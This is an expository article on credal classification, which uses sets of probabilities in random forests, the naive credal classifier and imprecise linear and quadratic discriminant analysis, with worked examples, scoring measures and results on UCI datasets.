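# Credal sets in classification: imprecise-probability versions of random forests and discriminant analysis

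## Classifiers, sets of probabilities and set-valued predictions

A classifier is a program that uses measurements of an object to assign it to one of several known classes, such as a patient to a diagnosis or an email to "spam" or "not spam". It learns from examples whose classes are already recorded. In credal classification, a branch of machine learning, the classifier works with a set of probability distributions over the possible classes rather than a single one. If every distribution in the set makes the same class the most probable, the classifier returns that class. If the most probable class differs between distributions, it can return all the classes that have not been ruled out instead of choosing one.

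Two standard methods with credal versions are the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and Gaussian discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. Researchers who develop these versions disagree about what the credal set is for. Some use it to abstain when the data do not support a single label. Others use it only during training, to try to improve a classifier that still returns one label. Others keep the ordinary prediction and use the set to score its reliability. Some statisticians doubt that a set is necessary, since one well-estimated distribution may serve the same purposes.

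### From class probabilities to a label

A precise classifier uses one probability distribution over the classes for each object and normally returns one class. The general rule, given in Nguyen's *Uncertainty reasoning and machine learning*, is to assign a loss to each pairing of predicted and true class, then return the class with the smallest expected loss. Under 0/1 loss, every error has a loss of 1 and a correct prediction has a loss of 0. A class with probability p then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the best prediction is the most probable class. Other losses can favour a less probable class. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer has a loss of 10, "cancer" is the better prediction even when its probability is only 0.2, because its expected loss is 0.8, compared with 2 for "healthy".

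A decision tree estimates class probabilities by counting training examples. Each internal node tests one feature, such as whether the temperature is above 38 degrees, and sends the object down a branch until it reaches a leaf, a node with no further test. The predicted probabilities are the class proportions among the training examples in that leaf, so three examples of class A and one of class B give A a probability of 3/4. The learning algorithm chooses its tests one at a time, often picking the one that most reduces the average Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy measures how mixed the classes at a node are, and for two classes it ranges from 0 bits when only one class is present to 1 bit for an even mix. For example, a node with eight examples of each class has an entropy of 1 bit, and a test that splits it into 7:1 and 1:7 reduces the average to 0.54 bits.

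Small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree. Moral-García, Mantas and colleagues, in *Bagging of Credal Decision Trees for Imprecise Classification*, describe how Leo Breiman's 1996 bagging procedure makes use of this instability. The procedure draws N examples with replacement from the N training examples, grows a tree on that sample, and repeats this for perhaps a hundred trees. Breiman's 2001 random forest also limits each test to a random selection of the features, so that the trees differ more. The forest can combine its trees by voting, where each tree votes for its most probable class and the class with the most votes wins, or by averaging the trees' leaf probabilities. The two methods can disagree, for example when an object lands in three leaves where the ratios of class A to class B are 3:2, 3:2 and 1:9. Class A wins the vote by two to one, but its average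 probability is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43, so averaging returns B.

Discriminant analysis goes the other way round: it models what the objects of each class look like and then obtains class probabilities by Bayes' rule. For each class c it estimates a prior probability π_c (usually the class's share of the training data), a mean μ_c, and a covariance matrix, which records how much the features spread and how they vary together. Writing f_c(x) for the Gaussian density with that mean and covariance,

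P(c | x) = π_c f_c(x) / Σ_j π_j f_j(x).

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses one covariance matrix V for all classes. The terms quadratic in x then cancel between classes, and the most probable class is the one with the largest score

xᵀV⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c + log π_c.

This is linear in x, so the boundaries between classes are straight lines or flat planes. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) gives each class its own matrix V_c, and the score becomes

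−½ log det V_c − ½ (x − μ_c)ᵀV_c⁻¹(x − μ_c) + log π_c,

which allows curved boundaries. The extra freedom costs data. With ten features a covariance matrix has 55 distinct entries, which LDA estimates once and QDA once per class.

In all these methods, the final probability does not show how much evidence supports it. A leaf with class counts of 3 and 1 gives the majority class a probability of 0.75, and so does a leaf with counts of 300 and 100. The same problem arises in a Gaussian model with one feature, equal priors, a variance of 1, and estimated means of 0 for class A and 2 for class B. An object at 1.2 belongs to B with probability 0.60. If the mean of B was estimated from only four training examples, its standard error is 0.5. Raising the mean by one standard error, to 2.5, would lower the probability of B to 0.47 and change the label to A. An object at 10 is eight standard deviations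 from the nearest class mean, yet the model assigns it to B with probability 0.99999998, although probably no training example was near it.

### Overlap between classes and lack of data

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates two sources of uncertainty that a single probability distribution does not distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as in the toss of a fair coin, where studying the coin further would not help predict how it lands. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The paper's example is the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may find the two meanings equally likely, as with the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary. In classification, aleatoric uncertainty arises when objects with the same measurements belong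 to different classes, and epistemic uncertainty is what more data or a better model would remove.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the line between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty depends on which features the problem includes, since two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely once a second is measured. They also divide epistemic uncertainty into model uncertainty, about whether the chosen family of models contains a good one, and approximation uncertainty, about how close the fitted model is to the best member of that family. A credal set built from leaf counts, or from possible positions of a class mean, mainly covers approximation uncertainty. If a class is not Gaussian, for example, shifting the mean of the Gaussian fitted to it does not help much.

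Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian view that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent forced to pick a label. They reply that a decision-maker can often refuse or postpone the decision, or collect the missing information, and that collecting information is only worthwhile when the uncertainty is epistemic.

### Credal sets and lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that are all treated as compatible with the evidence. A convex set contains every mixture of any two of its members, and a closed set contains its boundary. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomness within each distribution to represent aleatoric uncertainty and the size of the set to represent epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, a distribution is a single number, the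 probability of one of the classes, and a credal set is an interval. The set that contains only 0.5 describes a fair coin, with full aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The interval from 0 to 1 describes complete ignorance.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Suppose three models give classes A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the credal set consists of these three distributions and all their mixtures. Only the original three need checking, because the probability a mixture gives an event always lies within the range of theirs. Class A has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.6, B ranges from 0.2 to 0.3, and C from 0.1 to 0.4. The lower probability of an event is always 1 minus the upper probability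 of its complement, so the event "B or C" ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

Reducing a credal set to its lower and upper probabilities can lose information. González-García and colleagues note that different credal sets can share the same bounds, which is why the two main rules for choosing classes sometimes give different predictions.

Peter Walley developed the general theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. He interpreted the lower probability of an event as the highest price at which a person is willing to buy a bet that pays one unit if the event occurs. The upper probability is the lowest price at which the same person would sell that bet. At prices between the two, a person with little evidence can choose neither to buy nor to sell.

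### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The theory does not specify which set of probabilities to use. For class counts, the usual choice comes from Walley (1996), who posed the problem of predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag of unknown contents. Because the possible colours are not known in advance, Walley wanted a method whose answer does not depend on how they are listed. Standard Bayesian methods do not meet this requirement. Suppose one of six draws was red. The Bayes-Laplace rule, which adds one imaginary observation to every category, gives the next draw a probability of 2/8 of being red if the categories are "red" and "other", but 2/9 if they are "red", "blue" and "green".

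Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) turns a count into an interval. If n of N observations belong to a class, the probability of that class lies in

[n/(N+s), (n+s)/(N+s)],

where s is a positive number fixed in advance. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, offers a simple reading of s as a number of additional observations whose class is unknown. At the lower bound none of them belongs to the class, and at the upper bound all of them do. For the red marble with s = 1 the interval is [1/7, 2/7], however one divides up the remaining colours. (In classification the list of classes is normally fixed beforehand, so this independence counts for less there than it does with the marbles.)

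The formula comes from applying ordinary Bayesian updating to many priors. The standard prior for a list of class probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which has a total strength s and a share t for each class, with the shares summing to 1. After the data arrive, the expected probability of a class is (n + st)/(N + s). A Bayesian picks one set of shares, usually equal, but the IDM keeps every possible set, and the interval is the range of expected probabilities as t varies from 0 to 1. Bernard observes that a single symmetric prior gives a two-class event a probability of one half both before any data and after 100 observations of each class. The IDM with s = 1 gives [0, 1] in the first case and roughly [0.498, 0.502] in the second.

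With s = 1, the two leaves to which a precise tree assigns the same probabilities have different intervals. In the 3:1 leaf, class A has the interval [3/5, 4/5], or 0.600 to 0.800, and B has 0.200 to 0.400. In the 300:100 leaf, A has [300/401, 301/401], or 0.748 to 0.751, and B has 0.249 to 0.252. The width is s/(N+s) for every class, so it depends on the number of examples in the leaf, N, and not on how they divide among the classes. It reaches one half when N equals s. Bernard gives 1 and 2 as the suggested values of s, and the choice matters when data are few or mislabelled.

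### Which classes to return

With a set of distributions there may be no single most probable class, so the classifier needs a rule for deciding which classes to discard. Interval dominance drops a class when its upper probability is no higher than another class's lower probability. Maximality drops a class when one other class is more probable under every distribution in the set. Moral-García and colleagues call the first rule stochastic dominance and the second credal dominance.

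Interval dominance can keep a class that maximality drops. Suppose that the evidence fixes the ratio of A to B at 3:2 but leaves the probability of C anywhere between 0 and 0.4. When C is at 0, A has 0.6 and B has 0.4; when C is at 0.4, they have 0.36 and 0.24. The intervals are therefore 0.36 to 0.6 for A, 0.24 to 0.4 for B, and 0 to 0.4 for C. The upper probabilities of B and C are both above A's lower probability of 0.36, so interval dominance returns all three classes. Maximality drops B, because A is more probable than B in every distribution, but keeps C, which is more probable than A when C is at 0.4. The intervals do not record the ratio between A and B, so on their own they would also allow a distribution with A at 0.36 and B at 0.4.

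Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares these rules with several others, using bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first has the higher expected payoff at every admissible probability, so maximality discards the second, while interval dominance keeps both because their ranges of expected payoff overlap. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution. It also discards a sure payment of 2.35, because at each admissible probability some bet has a higher expected payoff. Maximality retains that payment because no single bet beats it at every admissible probability. Under all three rules, shrinking the credal set never adds to the surviving options,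 a property that matters for classification. The worst-case rule, which chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest, lacks this property and usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance.

For a tree leaf under the IDM, interval dominance and maximality give the same result. Moral-García and colleagues report that Joaquín Abellán proved this equivalence in 2012, and *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier* (Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) states it for all "reachable" probability intervals, meaning those in which each bound is attained by some distribution in the set. In a leaf, no constraint like the fixed 3:2 ratio links the classes, so assigning all s unknown observations to B puts class A at its lower bound and B at its upper bound in the same distribution. If the intervals overlap, B beats A in that distribution.

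The dominance test itself becomes very simple. Class A dominates B when

n_A/(N+s) ≥ (n_B+s)/(N+s), which is the same as n_A − n_B ≥ s.

The size of the leaf cancels, so one class eliminates another exactly when its count exceeds the other's by at least s.

| Leaf (A:B) | Interval for A, s = 1 | Interval for B, s = 1 | Returned at s = 1 | Returned at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | A and B | A and B |
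| 1:0 | 0.500 to 1 | 0 to 0.500 | A | A and B |
| 3:1 | 0.600 to 0.800 | 0.200 to 0.400 | A | A |
| 300:100 | 0.748 to 0.751 | 0.249 to 0.252 | A | A |
| 501:499 | 0.5005 to 0.5015 | 0.4985 to 0.4995 | A | A |
| 500:500 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | A and B | A and B |

Some of these results are surprising for a method known for caution. A leaf of 501:499 gets one label, although that label will be wrong almost half the time. This is intended, because the uncertainty in that leaf is nearly all aleatoric and the credal set represents the epistemic part. The result for the 1:0 leaf is harder to defend this way, because at s = 1 a single training example is enough to produce a single label. Counts are whole numbers, so at s = 1 a leaf returns several classes only when they tie for the largest count.

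The boundary cases depend on a convention. In the two papers by Moral-García and colleagues, A eliminates B when A is at least as probable throughout the set, and the table follows this rule. Troffaes requires A to be strictly more probable. Under his rule, the leaf of 1:0 would return both classes at s = 1, as would 3:1 and 501:499 at s = 2. The difference is not negligible in leaves with few examples, where small margins are common.

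### The naive credal classifier

The first classifier of this kind was an extension of naive Bayes to credal sets, which Zaffalon presented at a symposium in 1999. Zaffalon (2001), in *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier*, showed how to learn it from data with the IDM. The journal version, *The naive credal classifier* (2002), is the usual reference. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class, so it can multiply the prior probability of a class by the probability of each observed feature value given that class. The credal version starts from a set of priors and applies Bayes' rule to each. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, state that one class dominates another if it is more probable under every resulting posterior, and that the classifier returns every class that no other class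 dominates. They credit Zaffalon's 2002 paper with the name "credal classifier" for any method that returns sets of classes in this way.

Corani and Zaffalon tested a later version, which also handles missing values. They split the test cases of each data set by whether the credal classifier returned one class or several, then measured how ordinary naive Bayes performed on each part. On every data set, naive Bayes was much less accurate on the cases where the credal classifier returned several classes, and its probabilities there were also less reliable. The credal classifier therefore does identify hard cases, which an accuracy figure averaged over all cases does not show. It was sometimes too cautious in these experiments, especially with missing values, where it allows for the worst possible reason a value is missing.

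The naive credal classifier can also be too cautious when the data are complete. Moral-García and colleagues write its dominance test as a comparison between the product of one class's lower bounds and the product of its rival's upper bounds. If a feature value never occurred with class A in training, its lower bound given A is zero, and so is A's product. Class A then cannot eliminate any rival with a positive upper bound, however strongly the remaining features favour A. A tree leaf has only one set of counts to compare and avoids this problem, which partly explains why credal trees tend to return fewer classes.

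### How to score a set of classes

The accuracy of a precise classifier is the share of test cases it labels correctly. A set-valued prediction can be right without being useful, so researchers use several measures. Determinacy is the share of test cases for which the classifier returns exactly one class, and single-label accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Set accuracy is the share of multi-class predictions that contain the true class, and indeterminacy size is the average number of classes in those predictions.

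Moral-García and colleagues remark that none of these numbers can judge a classifier alone, and for that purpose researchers use scores that combine correctness with size. Discounted accuracy gives 1/k to a set of k classes that contains the true one and 0 to a set that does not. Two more generous scores keep the zero for errors but give a correct set of size k

u65 = 1.6/k − 0.6/k² and u80 = 2.2/k − 1.2/k².

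Discounted accuracy, u65 and u80 all give 1 to a correct single label. A correct pair scores 0.5 under discounted accuracy, 0.65 under u65 and 0.80 under u80, which gives the last two their names. A correct set of three scores 0.33, 0.47 and 0.60, respectively. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, link the extra credit to a decision-maker's aversion to variable results. Papers on credal trees also report MIC, which, with K classes, gives log(K/k) to a correct set of size k and subtracts log(K)/(K − 1) for an error. Returning every class therefore scores 0, and guessing one class at random scores 0 on average.

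An example from Nguyen illustrates the measures. Two doctors each examine 1,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. Doctor A finds 50 of the cancers and raises 100 false alarms. Doctor B gives the same answers, except that B answers "don't know" for 40 of the 50 people whose cancer A missed, which amounts to returning both classes. The last row of the table adds an imaginary doctor who answers "don't know" for everyone.

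| Doctor | Determinacy | Single-label accuracy | Set accuracy | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.850 | none | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.960 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| Always "don't know" | 0.000 | none | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.800 |

Doctor B scores higher than A on every combined measure, as B should, because B replaced 40 wrong answers with requests for further tests. The perfect set accuracy in the last two rows is uninformative, because with two classes a set containing both is always correct. For this reason Moral-García and colleagues test their credal trees only on problems with three or more classes, where a set of several classes can still omit the true one. The doctor who never commits to an answer scores 0.80 under u80, only 0.05 below doctor A.

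## Discriminant analysis with a set of possible class means

In one view of credal classification, a classifier should return every class that the evidence has not ruled out. Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke (2019) apply this view to LDA and QDA in *Imprecise Gaussian Discriminant Classification*. They argue that ordinary discriminant analysis makes many of its mistakes on objects whose two most probable classes are almost equally probable, and that returning both classes would avoid some of these mistakes. Discriminant analysis also works directly with continuous features. Carranza-Alarcón (2020) notes in *Distributionally robust, cautious inferences in supervised classification using imprecise probabilities* that most earlier credal classifiers accept only discrete features. To use the naive credal classifier on temperature, for example, one must first divide the scale into ranges.

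The imprecise version of discriminant analysis replaces the estimated mean of each class with a box of possible means. It drops a class only if some other class is more probable for every choice of means from the boxes.

### A prior that starts from ignorance and still learns

*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) points out that the vacuous model, the set of all possible priors, produces only vacuous posteriors. This set is the most direct way to express ignorance about a class mean, but it includes a prior that puts all its probability on 50 and another that puts it all on −50, and no amount of data changes either. Walley's remedy was a near-ignorance prior, a set of priors large enough to leave the quantities of interest completely open before any data arrive but small enough for the data to narrow their range afterwards. The IDM's set of priors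 is an example.

For a Gaussian mean μ, Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke take a near-ignorance set from work by Alessio Benavoli and Marco Zaffalon. Each prior in it is proportional to exp(ℓμ), where the slope ℓ can be any number between −c and c. A positive slope favours large means and a negative slope favours small ones. Suppose there is one feature with a variance of 1, and the n training examples of a class have the average x̄. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(μ − x̄)²/2). Multiplying it by the prior and completing the square gives a Gaussian posterior for μ with mean

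x̄ + ℓ/n.

As ℓ runs from −c to c, the posterior mean covers the interval from x̄ − c/n to x̄ + c/n. With several features, each has its own interval, and together the intervals form a box centred on the sample mean. The box is unbounded when n is zero and shrinks to a point as n grows. Ordinary discriminant analysis is the special case c = 0.

The constant c has the same role as s in the IDM, but it is harder to interpret because it is not a number of unseen observations and it depends on units. The half-width c/n has the feature's units, so a value of c that suits a length in metres gives a box a hundred times too narrow, relative to the data, if the length is in centimetres. Using a separate c for each feature, which the definition allows, or standardising the features beforehand would solve the problem.

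### The lowest density of one class against the highest of another

Only the class means vary. The covariance matrices stay at their sample estimates, and in the basic version each prior probability π_c stays at the class's share of the training data.

By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of classes A and B given an object x have the same denominator, so A is more probable when π_A f_A(x) exceeds π_B f_B(x). Maximality requires this for every pair of means in the two boxes. Because the mean of A can move independently of the mean of B, it is enough to check the worst case for A, with A's mean where it makes x least likely and B's mean where it makes x most likely:

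π_A · min f_A(x) > π_B · max f_B(x).

The classifier runs this test for each ordered pair of classes. The set it returns always contains the label that ordinary discriminant analysis would give, because the sample means lie at the centres of the boxes. The method can therefore only add classes to that label, not replace it when it is wrong.

The density depends on the mean through the scaled squared distance (x − μ)ᵀV⁻¹(x − μ), and is highest where this distance is smallest and lowest where it is largest. The distance is a convex function of μ, so moving downhill from any point in the box leads to the minimum, and standard algorithms find it in polynomial time. Finding the maximum takes much more work. It is always at a corner of the box, and a box in p dimensions has 2^p corners, or 1,024 for ten features and more than 17 billion for 34.

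Correlation between features makes it hard to guess which corner is farthest in scaled distance. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the difference between the object and the possible means runs from 0.5 to 1.5 on each feature. The corner (1.5, 1.5) is farthest in ordinary distance, but its scaled squared distance is only 2.4, because strongly correlated features often deviate from their means together. The scaled squared distance at (1.5, 0.5) is 6.1.

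The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke use branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the box into smaller ones and calculates an upper limit on the distance within each. It discards any box whose limit is below the largest distance found so far. They report average running times from 0.56 seconds on a dataset with four features to 34.85 seconds on one with eleven. A later application, *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022), uses a faster approximate solver and reports no loss in the overall quality of its cautious predictions. However, an approximate solver that stops at the wrong corner overstates the lowest density, so the classifier may drop a class it should keep.

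### Where the classifier abstains

Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1, two equally common classes have sample means of −1 and 1, and c is 2. With four training examples per class, the half-width c/n is 0.5, so the mean of A lies between −1.5 and −0.5 and the mean of B between 0.5 and 1.5. For an object x between the classes, the worst case for A puts A's mean at −1.5 and B's at 0.5. Even then, x is closer to A's mean if x + 1.5 < 0.5 − x, which means x < −0.5, and the classifier returns only A. By symmetry, it returns only B above 0.5, and it returns both classes for objects in [−0.5, 0.5]. With 40 examples per class, this interval shrinks to [−0.05, 0.05].

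| Examples per class | Abstention zone | Standard error of each mean | Chance that the zone contains the true boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 85% |
| 40 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 35% |
| 400 | −0.005 to 0.005 | 0.05 | 11% |

The last column gives the chance that a zone built from a fresh training sample would include 0, the true boundary, if the true means are −1 and 1. The chance falls as data accumulate because the box shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the sampling error of a mean shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The spread of each posterior does reflect sampling error, but the method uses only the posterior means. The box therefore measures how far the choice of prior could move the estimate and is not a confidence region. To keep the chance steady, c would have to grow with √n. Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke treat c as a tuning parameter and plot u65 and u80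 against it for one of their datasets.

At the other extreme, two examples per class give a half-width of 1, and the boxes meet at 0. Both classes could then have the same mean, so the classifier returns both for every object.

In this example, the classifier is not cautious about an object far from all the training data. At x = 10 with four examples per class, the possible means of B are at most 9.5 away and those of A are at least 10.5 away. The lower probability of B, which is its probability in the worst case, is therefore 0.99995, and the classifier chooses B. At x = 100 the margin is even larger.

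With two features, whether an object far from the data gets both classes depends on the direction in which it lies. Let the sample means be (−1, 0) for class A and (1, 0) for class B, with uncorrelated features of variance 1 and 40 examples per class. Ordinary LDA puts the boundary on the vertical line through 0. For a height x₂ between 0.05 and 19, the abstention zone extends 0.05(1 + |x₂|) to each side of that line, so its half-width is 0.10 at height 1 and 0.55 at height 10. An object at (0.4, 0) gets the single label B, while one at (0.4, 10) gets both classes, although ordinary LDA gives B a probability of 0.69 in both cases. The zone widens because the heights of the two means are also uncertain. If A's mean is slightly higher than B's, the boundary tilts, and a small tilt moves it a long way at height 10. Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke point out that even the linear version therefore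 has abstention zones whose edges are not straight lines. An object at (10, 0) is as far from the data as one at (0, 10), but it gets the label B alone because it is also far from the boundary.

### Cheaper and more general versions

The hard optimisation is unnecessary if the features are uncorrelated within each class. The squared distance is then a sum with one term per feature, so the farthest corner combines the farther end of every interval. Carranza-Alarcón describes four versions of the classifier, which differ only in the covariance matrix.

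| Version | Covariance matrix | Cost with p features |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise QDA | One full matrix per class | At least p² |
| Imprecise LDA | One full matrix for all classes | At least p² |
| Imprecise naive discriminant analysis | One diagonal matrix per class | Proportional to p |
| Imprecise Euclidean discriminant analysis | Every variance 1, no correlation | Proportional to p |

The class frequencies can vary too. The dominance test is linear in them, so the worst case lies at an extreme point of their credal set. Carranza-Alarcón reports that checking those points or using linear programming adds little computation. In the one-feature example with four examples per class, the IDM with s = 1 puts each class frequency between 4/9 and 5/9, which widens the abstention zone from [−0.5, 0.5] to about [−0.61, 0.61].

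The method also works with losses other than 0/1, because the same lowest and highest densities determine whether one prediction has the lower expected loss throughout the set. Suppose A is "healthy" and B is "cancer", with the earlier losses of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed cancer. If the class frequencies are again precise, ordinary discriminant analysis predicts cancer for measurements above −1.15. The imprecise version with four examples per class predicts cancer alone above −0.65 and healthy alone below −2.30, and returns both classes in between. The higher loss for a missed cancer moves this zone towards the healthy class and widens it from 1 unit to 1.66.

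### Results on nine datasets

Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke tested imprecise LDA and QDA on nine datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare classifiers. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table compares the accuracy of the precise classifiers with the u65 and u80 scores of the imprecise ones, in per cent.

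| Dataset (examples, features, classes) | LDA | Imprecise LDA, u65 | Imprecise LDA, u80 | QDA | Imprecise QDA, u65 | Imprecise QDA, u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (150, 4, 3) | 97.96 | 97.16 | 98.38 | 97.29 | 97.13 | 98.08 |
| Wine (178, 13, 3) | 98.85 | 98.95 | 98.99 | 99.03 | 99.09 | 99.39 |
| Forest (198, 27, 4) | 94.61 | 94.05 | 94.56 | 89.43 | 88.90 | 91.77 |
| Seeds (210, 7, 3) | 96.35 | 96.51 | 96.59 | 94.64 | 94.72 | 95.20 |
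| Dermatology (385, 34, 6) | 96.58 | 96.94 | 97.06 | 82.47 | 84.05 | 84.24 |
| Vehicle (846, 18, 4) | 77.96 | 79.59 | 81.98 | 85.07 | 86.13 | 87.96 |
| Vowel (990, 10, 11) | 60.10 | 62.41 | 67.45 | 87.83 | 88.40 | 89.96 |
| Wine quality (1,599, 11, 6) | 59.25 | 60.31 | 65.83 | 55.62 | 60.36 | 65.85 |
| Wall-following (5,456, 24, 4) | 67.96 | 66.65 | 71.34 | 65.87 | 69.75 | 71.79 |
| Mean of the nine rows | 83.3 | 83.6 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 87.1 |

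The averages Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke printed do not match the rows of their table. The largest discrepancy is for precise QDA, which they report as 80.3 although the rows average 84.1. With recomputed averages, imprecise QDA gains 1.3 points over precise QDA at u65, rather than the 5.0 given by the printed averages, and imprecise LDA gains only 0.3 over precise LDA.

At u65 the imprecise version loses to LDA on iris, forest and wall-following, and to QDA on iris and forest. At u80 it loses only to LDA on forest, by 0.05 points. The iris figures for LDA help to explain the difference. If both scores come from the same predictions, they are consistent with a classifier that returned a correct pair for about 8% of the flowers and a correct single label for the rest. Ordinary LDA misclassifies 2% of the flowers, so it was right on about three quarters of those given pairs. Replacing a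 single label with a correct pair raises u65 only where the single label is right less than 65% of the time, and raises u80 only where it is right less than 80% of the time. Three quarters lies between the two, so the pairs on iris would lower u65 and raise u80.

The 2019 conference abstract also claims that the number of set-valued predictions is "not too high" and that they fall on objects for which the precise classifier's accuracy drops. The journal version of *Imprecise Gaussian Discriminant Classification* (2021) repeats the second claim, which matches what Corani and Zaffalon found for the naive credal classifier. Whether the first claim holds depends on the dataset. A correct set adds at most 0.15 more to u80 than to u65, so if both scores were computed from the same predictions, imprecise LDA must have returned several classes for at least a third of the cases on vowel and wine quality.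 That may be reasonable for problems on which LDA is right only 60% of the time, but it is a large share to leave for the user to resolve.

On the vowel data, the choice between LDA and QDA matters far more than the box of means, which does not cover uncertainty about the model. Allowing each class its own covariance matrix, as QDA does, raises accuracy from 60.1% to 87.8%, whereas imprecise LDA reaches only 67.5% even with the generous u80 credit.

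### The covariance stays precise

On dermatology the order reverses, and QDA is 14 points less accurate than LDA. With 34 features, each class's covariance matrix has 595 distinct entries, which QDA has to estimate from only about 58 training examples per class. The means are much easier to estimate, since each has only 34 entries. The imprecise version allows for error in the means but not in the covariance matrices, and it recovers less than 2 of the 14 points. Its u65 and u80 scores differ by only 0.19, which suggests it seldom returned more than one class.

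*Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* points to the same weakness. It applies the classifiers to problems where each object has several yes-or-no labels, and trains them on increasing shares of the data. For most versions, the labels the classifier did predict were more reliable than the precise classifier's when data were scarce, and the two converged as data accumulated. Imprecise QDA also abstained more on small samples, but its errors did not follow the same pattern. The paper attributes this to unstable covariance estimates from few examples, which cause more mistakes on the labels the classifier does predict.

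A precise covariance also explains why the object at x = 10 received a single label. If the means are fixed at −1 and 1 but the variance of each class can be anything from 0.8 to 1.25, the classifier still returns B alone at x = 2. Beyond about x = 9.1 it returns both classes, because the object could belong to a widely spread class A as easily as to a tightly packed class B. Uncertainty about the spread of a class matters most far from its mean, where one would want the classifier's output to reflect the lack of data. This result requires a separate variance for each class. If both classes share one unknown variance, as in LDA, the classifier returns B alone at x = 10 whatever that variance is.

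Carranza-Alarcón and Destercke list an imprecise covariance matrix as future work. They propose either a set of priors over the matrix or intervals for its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which describe the lengths and directions of the axes of the Gaussian's elliptical contours. In 2020, Carranza-Alarcón still listed the problem as open, along with handling large numbers of classes and features. Imprecise QDA nevertheless did fairly well in a synthetic test with shifted class means and little training data.

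### Imprecise measurements and discrete profiles

*Interval Discriminant Analysis* (Nivlet, Fournier and Royer, 2001) had already applied imprecise probability to Gaussian discriminant analysis at an earlier meeting of the symposium where the 2019 paper appeared, although that paper's abstract describes this as not yet done. The earlier work dealt with a different source of uncertainty. In petroleum exploration, geophysicists use classifiers to interpret seismic and borehole measurements. They can rarely repeat these measurements, so they have no distribution of errors and know only that each value lies within some interval. *Interval Discriminant Analysis* carries these intervals through every step of the analysis, from class means and covariances to class densities and posterior probabilities.

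The main difficulty is that interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a separate quantity. If x lies between −1 and 1, multiplying the interval by itself gives −1 to 1, although x² cannot be negative. The Gaussian density contains x − μ twice, so the bounds quickly become too wide to use. Nivlet and colleagues reduce the problem by rotating the features so that the covariance matrix becomes nearly diagonal, then splitting the box of possible means into smaller boxes and combining the results. They treat the axis directions as known and put all the imprecision into the eigenvalues, which they identify as the main source of approximation.

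Their example has three well-separated classes with 100 training objects each, and measurement errors of ±0.07 on one feature and ±0.11 on the other. For one test object, direct interval arithmetic gave every class a posterior probability interval of 0 to 1. Splitting each box of means into 20 parts reduced the third class's probability to 0 and narrowed the interval for the other two to 0.01 to 0.99, so the classifier returned those two. In one region far from the training data, ordinary QDA chose the second class, although the objects of the first and third classes appeared much closer. The interval version returned all three classes there. A precise covariance rules out this behaviour at x = 10 in the one-feature example.

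More data do not reduce this uncertainty, because all the measurements might be off in the same direction. The interval for a class mean stays at ±0.07 however many objects the class has, whereas the box of half-width c/n shrinks towards a point as n grows. The two methods address different problems, so a user with few examples and poor instruments might want both.

The Credal Discrete Classifier drops the Gaussian assumption. It builds on the discrete Bayesian classifier, which divides the space of measurements into regions and estimates class probabilities in each, as Chen, Gilet and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust Discrete Bayesian Classifier Under Covariate and Label Noise*. The classifier uses only an object's region, called its profile, much as a decision tree uses only the leaf an object falls into. This avoids estimating a covariance matrix, but the number of profiles must stay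 manageable. Cutting each of ten features into three ranges would produce 59,049 profiles.

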